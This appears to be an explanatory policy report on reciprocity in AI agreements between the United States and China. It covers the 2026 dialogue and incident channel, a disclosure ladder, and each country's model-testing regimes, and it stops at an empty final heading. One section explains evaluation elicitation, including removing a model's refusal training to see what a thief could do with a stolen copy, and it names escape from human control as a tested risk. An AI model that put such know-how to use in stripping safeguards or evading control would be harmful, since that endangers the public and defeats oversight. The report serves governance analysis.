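# Procedural reciprocity in AI agreements between technologically unequal powers

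## What does procedural reciprocity mean?

An agreement on artificial intelligence between two states might include the clause "each party shall test its frontier models before release". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Testing here means running a safety evaluation, a structured check of whether the model behaves in unsafe ways or has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The agreement might also say "each party shall give the other its test results". Both clauses bind the two states in identical words, but a state can comply with the first without revealing anything about its models, while the second requires it to share what it has learned.

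The testing clause is an example of procedural reciprocity, in which each party accepts the same duty to follow a procedure, whatever its capabilities, and need not disclose the results. The results clause is an example of content reciprocity, in which each party gives the other something similar in substance, such as test results, data about capabilities or an equal limit on what it builds. Some arrangements mix the two. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, a standing line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI malfunction, theft or misuse. The duty to keep the line open is procedural, while any warning sent over it includes some content.

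"Procedural reciprocity" is a descriptive label that few writers use, and it is not a term of treaty law. In the debate over AI between the United States and China, "reciprocity" can mean an exchange. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai named reciprocity as the first of three principles for cooperation, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai meant mutual exchange on incident reporting, methods for evaluating models, and red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Cai also said that China would not accept being fitted into assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. On that view, identical wording is not enough, because it also matters who wrote the procedure. Suggestions from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing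 included "joint or parallel scenario exercises". A parallel exercise, which each state could run for itself, comes close to procedural reciprocity.

Two countries can also put identical wording into practice differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and transparency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for testing before deployment, and a resolution of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. The comparison is now dated, since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and the Biden order has since lost its force. Its findings also support a testing clause more than a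 results clause, because the transparency in these documents is mostly towards the users of an AI system, not towards a rival government. Earlier work cited in the paper found that American rules tend to prohibit particular practices while China licenses certain systems, so "test before release" could mean a company's own check in the United States and a step towards an official permit in China.

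### The disclosure ladder

Other promises are possible between the testing clause and the results clause. They form four steps, each opening a different part of the procedure to the other state.

| Step | What the other state learns | A clause at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there is a testing procedure | "Each party shall test its frontier models before release" |
| Method | How the procedure works: which dangers it covers, who runs it, what counts as failure | "Each party shall share its testing protocol" |
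| Pass or fail | Whether a particular model met the standard | "Each party shall confirm that each released model has passed" |
| Findings | What the test showed: scores, capabilities, weaknesses | "Each party shall give the other its test results" |

The testing clause barely reaches the lowest step, because a state that signs tells its partner that it has a procedure or will set one up, but need not announce any particular test. The results clause reaches the highest step.

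Procedural reciprocity clearly covers disclosing that a test exists and what method it uses. Reporting whether a model passed is the borderline case. The result is something the procedure finds, so a duty to report it is strictly a thin form of content reciprocity. A state learns very little from a pass unless it also knows what the test was and where the pass mark lay, because even a very dangerous model could pass an easy test.

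Method also has several parts, which can be disclosed separately. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering five fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. It published its findings and named the benchmarks, but two of the nine were held-out sets, whose tasks were not public. CAISI had built one of these, a software engineering test, itself. Apart from any rivalry between states, there is a technical reason to keep tasks private, because a high score shows little about a model's ability if the model was trained on the tasks. Two states that promised each other full disclosure of method would therefore still have reason to withhold the test questions.

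### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane drew the best-known distinction between kinds of reciprocity. In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), he argued that because world politics has no common government, cooperation cannot depend on central enforcement, and whatever produces it must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity is attractive because states can apply it without a court or a police force. In a reciprocal relationship, each side's conduct depends on what the other has done, and the things they exchange are of roughly equal value.

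In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange items of equivalent value, as when two governments trade one tariff cut for another. In diffuse reciprocity, a state behaves well towards others out of a general sense of obligation, without keeping an exact account, and expects the benefits to even out over time and perhaps across a whole group of states.

The results clause is a plain case of specific reciprocity, in which the states exchange one report for another. The testing clause fits less well because, although two named states owe the same act, neither hands anything over to the other. Each state gains a lower chance that the other's models will cause an accident or a crime that crosses the border, and nobody measures whether the two gains are equal. The clause therefore has the form of specific reciprocity, but its benefits are balanced only as loosely as in diffuse reciprocity.

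This affects how well the promise can sustain itself. If one state stops sending test reports, the other can stop too, and the prospect of losing the reports gives both a reason to continue. The same threat is weak under the testing clause. A state that sees no results may not notice that its partner has stopped testing, and even if it does, it would gain little by stopping its own tests, because it would then be releasing untested models among its own population. But a government that wants the tests for domestic reasons will probably continue them whatever its partner does, so the testing clause may need less enforcement.

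### Obligations of conduct and of result

International lawyers also sort duties by whether a state owes an effort or an outcome. A prominent recent example is the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, an obligation of conduct requires a state to use its best efforts and exercise due diligence towards an aim, and the state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. An obligation of result requires a specific outcome, and the law firm gives the adoption of national policies as one example.

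Procedural reciprocity can involve obligations of result as well as conduct, so the distinction between procedural and content reciprocity does not match the one between conduct and result. Adopting a national policy is a procedural step, yet the Court counts it as a result, presumably because a state either has adopted the policy or has not. The testing clause likewise creates an obligation of result, because a given model either has or has not been tested before its release. A clause reading "Each party shall use its best efforts to test its frontier models" would create an obligation of conduct. The difference matters between unequal parties because the means at a state's disposal vary with its wealth and expertise.

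Neither version guarantees a safe model. A state that tests a model, discovers a serious danger and releases the model anyway has fully complied with the testing clause. To prohibit this, the parties would need a further duty to act on what they find. It could be a duty of conduct ("shall take appropriate measures") or of result ("shall not release a model that fails"). Either could remain procedural, with each state judging its own models in private.

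The legal meanings of "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result" are not fully settled. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who worked on the law of state responsibility for the United Nations, distinguished them by how much freedom a state has to choose its means. An obligation of conduct prescribed a particular course of action, while an obligation of result let the state choose how to achieve the result. *Reviewing the difficulties of codification* (Dupuy, 1999) examines this classification. A clause that laid down a detailed testing protocol would be an obligation of conduct in Ago's sense but could still be an obligation of result in the Court's. Negotiators would do better to write out what each state owes than to rely on either label.

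### How unequal are the United States and China?

"Technologically unequal" here means that one party, the leading state, has more capable AI systems than the other, the trailing state. The United States leads China. Most published estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries.

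Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier, so China leads in open-weight models.

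The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared that with 157 for an OpenAI model from March, 162 for its successor from April and 171 for the two current leaders, and warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a slightly lower estimate of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

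Estimates of the technological gap depend on how it is measured. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. At the other extreme, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model entered another general index in October with 55 points, behind only one closed model, at 58. These estimates all put the same country ahead, but they differ by a factor of three or more on the size of the gap.

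A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its launch. Yet Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American study of its skill at cyberattacks, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The cyberattack scores are probably more informative than the lag for a government worried about attacks on its power grid.

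All these figures describe publicly available models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and this caution applies to both Chinese and American laboratories. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale through Moonshot's service from 23 October, 12 days before the release of its weights, which is the date Raschka counts from. If a Chinese laboratory or ministry kept its best system private, an open-weight comparison would omit it, while a secret American system would make the true gap wider than the published one.

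The scores also omit computing power, which limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how widely it can deploy what it has built. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The amount of capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months. If these shares hold, the absolute difference in capacity between the two countries will keep growing even while the best Chinese models stay a few months behind.

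The choice between a testing clause and a results clause would matter less between equals, since each side would receive reports about as valuable as those it gave. With a gap of this kind, American test results would describe abilities that Chinese laboratories may not reach for months, while Chinese results would mostly describe abilities that American laboratories have already seen, often in models that an American agency can download and test itself. The testing clause avoids this uneven trade by letting each state keep its results, but it also denies the trailing state the information it might most want. It is unclear whether the same wording can serve both a state that wants to keep its lead and a state that wants to close the gap.

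## What have the United States and China promised each other on AI?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Their promises consist of a few sentences in official statements and some remarks that officials made to journalists. Some of the promises appear in both governments' texts in almost the same words, which is good evidence that both accepted them. Others appear in only one government's account.

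### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director of the White House National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several other Chinese bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, took part in a supporting role. In its view, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

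Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that the two sides later agreed to arrange a second round. That round never took place. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed, as did the envoy's position at the State Department. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

The one concrete result of 2024 came in Lima that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision. As worded, it lets each state use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces, for example to detect an incoming attack, and neither has to show the other how its chain of command works. It is therefore an early case of procedural reciprocity, though one in which the gap in AI capability hardly matters, since a state needs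 no advanced model to keep a person in charge of a launch. Before the talks of September 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the leaders discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over it. Their promise to talk about AI became public a few days later, on 19 May, when the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency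 Xinhua, gave no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose for the talks, which was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He said the talks could start within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). By July the two governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and China was asking for technical talks instead of political ones. Domino Theory reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, had meanwhile met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting, and that both countries had signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

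Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thought the first session would probably produce limited outcomes, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Sacks thought a channel for both sides to share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents would be an important start.

The session took place in New York on 20 September, about four months after the Beijing summit, as part of a round of trade talks. Bessent led the American team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one, so economic officials had taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats handled in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one short sentence about AI below its headline. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce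 ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the Geneva meeting, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

The leaders' public remarks before the agreement suggested different approaches to AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

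### The American and Chinese texts of September

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the clauses on AI, with the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, whether or not it exceeds human ability.

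| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
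| The name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two versions are so similar that officials very probably negotiated a common text, into which each government then inserted its own term for the technology. The dialogue and the channel are therefore the best documented of the 2026 promises.

The largest difference between the two accounts is the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). None of the eight items on the Chinese list mentions this, and the item on the dialogue uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of the leaders' next meeting, in November. If Xi did agree to the new name, the agreement has not visibly affected China's official English.

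The choice of name should not change what the channel covers, because the American government uses "SI" for the whole field. Trump said he objected to the old term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But someone who read the American text literally could conclude that the channel covers only incidents involving systems smarter than people, a reading that "AI incidents" does not allow. A sentence saying that the two terms mean the same thing would remove the doubt.

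The other differences are smaller. The White House wrote as though the dialogue already existed, while China recorded an agreement to establish it. Both governments nevertheless referred to the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York session as the first. Unlike "in November", "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

The American proposal in New York had concerned incidents related to national security, but neither published clause contains that limit or any other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Neither text includes the joint monitoring that Sacks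 had hoped for, or any duty to test models or keep people in charge of them. The September agreement therefore binds the two states to talk about AI but does not govern how either of them builds or uses it.

The word "reciprocity" appears in both texts, in the promise to build a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". It describes the whole relationship, including trade, and neither government explained what it would mean for AI. Soon afterwards, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance".

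The last item on the Chinese list is a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The sentence on the memorandum does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the two countries would handle an accident with a military AI system through the military line, the AI channel or both.

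### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Testing and human oversight first came up publicly in a speech Bessent gave in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

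Bessent's word "serious" does not appear in either September text. It is the closest thing to a published threshold, but one side's speech does not bind the other, and he did not say how serious an incident would have to be.

Bessent also expressed only an expectation, and did not say that China had agreed to exchange testing practices. An exchange would not oblige either state to follow the practices, but it would bring the two countries to the method step of the disclosure ladder.

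### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. The published accounts of what they agreed come from four occasions and do not match.

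Xinhua published the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the same day. In its one sentence on AI, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders had agreed, though it did report an agreement on an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The remarks it attributed to Trump do not mention AI.

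Trump told NBC News that day that the leaders thought it positive to have some guardrails on the technology, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report of the interview. He told Fox News the same day that he and Xi both favoured regulation of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's Dutch report, *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026). News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), drawing on Reuters, added that the two would work on reasonable rules, and noted that the Chinese embassy's account contained no specific new rules.

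This was a change of tone from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. But his policy had hardly changed, since earlier on the same trip he had told an APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if the rules he had in mind were national, or part of an arrangement between only the United States and China.

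Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, after returning from China. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him repeating later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

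Bessent's first statement covers every military decision involving AI, even the choice of a supply route. His restatement covers only the launch of a major operation, which would leave out most uses of AI in combat. No published text shows which version the leaders accepted, if they accepted either in those words.

The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts the point on military decisions or Trump's point on guardrails. Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include military decisions and China had already accepted a narrower promise of the same kind for nuclear weapons in Lima. But in September China published the agreed clauses on AI almost word for word, and in November it published nothing comparable. Until it does, the military promise is best treated as an American report of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans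 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent insisted that this understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. In the same interview, Bessent defended the restrictions and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A promise to involve humans in military decisions can coexist with these restrictions because it does not require either state to share technology or limit its models.

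### The commitments classified

The next table sets out what each promise requires of the two states and how far it would expose either one to scrutiny by the other. It leaves out the Geneva talks, which lapsed, and the military memorandum, which is not specific to AI.

| Duty | Form | Step on the disclosure ladder | Legal status | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Procedural | Existence | Political commitment, affirmed by both presidents | What counts as control |
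| Hold a dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | Procedural | None required | Political commitment, in both governments' texts | Members, agenda, how often it meets |
| Set up an incident channel (September 2026) | Procedural, but each warning carries some content | Existence of the line; a warning may reveal some findings | Political commitment, in both governments' texts | What an incident is, when to warn, what to say |
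| Exchange best practices on testing and human judgment (10 November 2026) | Procedural | Method | American expectation, not yet a commitment | Which practices, in how much detail |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (19 November 2026) | Procedural | Existence | Reported by the American side only | "Involved", "major", which decisions |
| Have minimal guardrails or reasonable rules (19 November 2026) | Unclear | None | Reported by the American side only | Everything, since the leaders discussed no definitions |

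A political commitment is a promise that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. A state that breaks one may lose trust or provoke a protest, but it does not violate international law. The September clauses appear to be political commitments, because each government issued its own text and the clauses use "agree" and "will", where treaties normally use "shall".

None of the duties requires either state to report whether a model passed a test or what the test found. The promises that both governments have published in 2026 are the least demanding ones, to meet and keep in touch. The promises that each state would test its own AI or keep people in charge of it come only from American officials. The exception is the 2024 nuclear statement, which both presidents affirmed and which concerns each state's own conduct.

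### What remained unpublished in early December 2026

Neither government appears to have said who will run the dialogue. Bessent and He led the New York session, but they are senior politicians who also have to manage the whole economic relationship, and China had spent part of the summer working out which ministries to send. The choice matters because Asia Society traced the end of the Geneva channel to its staffing.

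For the incident channel, the governments have also published no definition of an incident, no threshold for an alert and no description of what an alert should contain. They have not named the offices at either end or announced that the channel is open. Nor have they published a text of the military understanding or said whether the action plan promised in Shenzhen will cover AI.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, as promised in the Chinese text. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the leaders but no meeting of officials on AI. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" was the leaders' meeting. If so, the two governments kept to their timetable, but only through a few remarks at a summit that also dealt with trade and Taiwan. If they meant a working session, they either missed the date or met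 without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have unfinished business on tariffs.

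## What do promises of testing and human oversight require if nothing is disclosed?

Apart from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the United States and China have published no joint clause on testing AI or keeping people in charge of it. If they agree on one that doesn't require them to show each other any results, each government will decide for itself whatever the wording leaves open, which is a great deal in the case of testing.

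### The choices inside a duty to test

Suppose the two governments signed this invented clause: "Each party shall ensure that its frontier models undergo a safety evaluation before release, and shall take appropriate measures in the light of the results." Officials would have to make at least six decisions before anyone could run a test.

The governments would have to decide which models a promise of testing covers. They could set a threshold for the computing power used in training or for the score on a test of ability, or they could list products by name. The promise would cover less if it required testing only before "release". A company may use a new model in its own research for months, or offer it to a few chosen customers, before the public can buy it, and it might never have to test a model that it never sells to the public.

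Officials would also choose which risks to test for and who runs the tests. A model that is useless for making a pathogen can still be very useful for breaking into a network, so a government can't judge one risk from a test of the other. Developers know their own models best, but they profit when their models pass. A government laboratory has less to gain and may have the secret knowledge needed to test weapons risks properly, though it needs staff who can keep up with the newest systems.

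Testers must also decide how hard to try to draw out a capability, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts will almost certainly fail a single trial, but it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent trials (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Giving the model software tools and more running time can raise the success rate of each attempt. Developers also train many models to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who stops at the refusal learns how the product treats an ordinary customer. Removing the refusal training first shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. This second test matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the training.

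The last two decisions are what counts as failure and what must happen after it. Failure could mean reaching a fixed level of dangerous ability, or only being more dangerous than models already on the market. The "appropriate measures" that follow could range from cancelling the release to writing a memo.

The next table shows how two imaginary states might carry out the clause.

| Choice | Strict state | Lax state |
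|---|---|---|
| Which models | All models above a set amount of training computation, including those in internal use | Each company's best-selling model |
| Which risks | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, escape from human control | One risk, which the developer picks |
| Who tests | A government laboratory with full access to the model | The developer |
| How hard the test tries | Weeks of work with tools, hundreds of attempts, refusals removed | One attempt per question, through the ordinary product |
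| What counts as failure | Real help to a novice with a dangerous task | A worse score than the developer's previous model |
| What must follow | No release until the model passes a second test | A note in the developer's files |

Both states have complied, and both can truthfully announce that they test their frontier models before release. Yet the lax state could sell a model that the strict state would have blocked. Negotiators could prevent much of this difference without requiring the states to disclose results, by specifying in the clause which risks to test for, who does the testing and what happens if a model fails. Effort would be the hardest to specify, because a bored or unskilled tester could still meet a requirement to make 100 attempts.

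### Testing in the United States

The American government has no general power to make a company submit a new model for testing. The main federal arrangements are voluntary.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government, according to Asia Society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. In a narrower programme, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has run classified tests since April 2024 of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

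CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. One director lasted days in April and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing research and has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear that politics will now influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

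On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which added a second route that deals only with skill at cyberattacks. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials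 had pushed for 14.

The order specifies which risk to test for and who does the testing, but a secret threshold determines which models are covered. It does not require any action after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps in coverage: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

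Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Asia Society attributes the secrecy over the benchmark to a fear that published thresholds would reveal something about American cyber operations. The secrecy makes it harder for the United States and China to exchange best practices on testing, as Treasury Secretary Bessent expects them to do. American officials would have to show Chinese officials more than they have shown the American public, or discuss only general methods and leave out the classified benchmark.

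The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies that signed it to police themselves. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They accepted controls on their frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) called the pact voluntary but "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Independent audits are the part most useful to an outsider, but an auditor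 might check only that a company followed its own rules, however weak.

The American system is less voluntary in a crisis than it is on paper. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Asia Society describes what is probably the same episode, in which the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. So the government can sometimes act on a known danger, even though it cannot require the test that would reveal one.

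### Testing in China

China has a compulsory test, but officials designed it mainly to check what a chatbot might write. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

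In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document to guide these assessments. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Human assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. This gives China a clear pass mark, which the published American arrangements lack. But a model could pass and still be highly capable of hacking. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company or research institute develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a powerful system used only internally.

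Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that come closer to American concerns. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other firms signed AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal security structures. The text closely resembles the Seoul Commitments, which leading Western developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed in May 2024.

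The Seoul signatories were to identify red lines, meaning levels of danger that a model must not exceed, and plan what to do if one did. The Chinese commitments concentrate more on securing data and infrastructure, and have their own provision on open-source models. Because they don't require red lines, a Chinese firm could keep its promise to red-team a model without deciding in advance what result would stop the release. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

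China also has a technical network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which brings together research institutions and gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it is not a regulator. Asia Society concludes that China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, though many ministries and agencies have some claim to the subject.

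### How far the two systems match

| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What it mainly covers | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | No | Capabilities and security of advanced models | Government centre |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No | Skill at cyberattacks | Security agencies, in a classified process |
| White House Accord (US) | No | Companies' controls on frontier models | Companies and outside auditors |
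| Assessment and registration (China) | Yes, for public services that can shape opinion | What the model writes | Provider, under the internet regulator |
| AI Safety Commitments (China) | No, but with ministry backing | Severe threats and security | Companies |

The two countries are most alike in their companies' promises to red-team their own models, which is also where the state has least authority. The government programmes have little in common. American agencies test for dangerous abilities but need the developer's consent, while the Chinese regulator can require an assessment but mostly assesses content. The dangers that concern the two governments overlap somewhat, since China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society thinks this misuse might be easier to discuss early on than cyberattacks, because neither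 government wants knowledge of how to make these weapons to reach third parties.

The hypothetical clause would cause trouble for both governments. The United States could not honestly promise to "ensure" that every frontier model is tested while American developers are free to decline. It would have to pass a new law or use a weaker verb, such as "encourage". China could make the promise for most public chatbots under its present rules, but American officials would be very unlikely to accept a check for political content as a safety evaluation.

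### Is a secret test worth promising?

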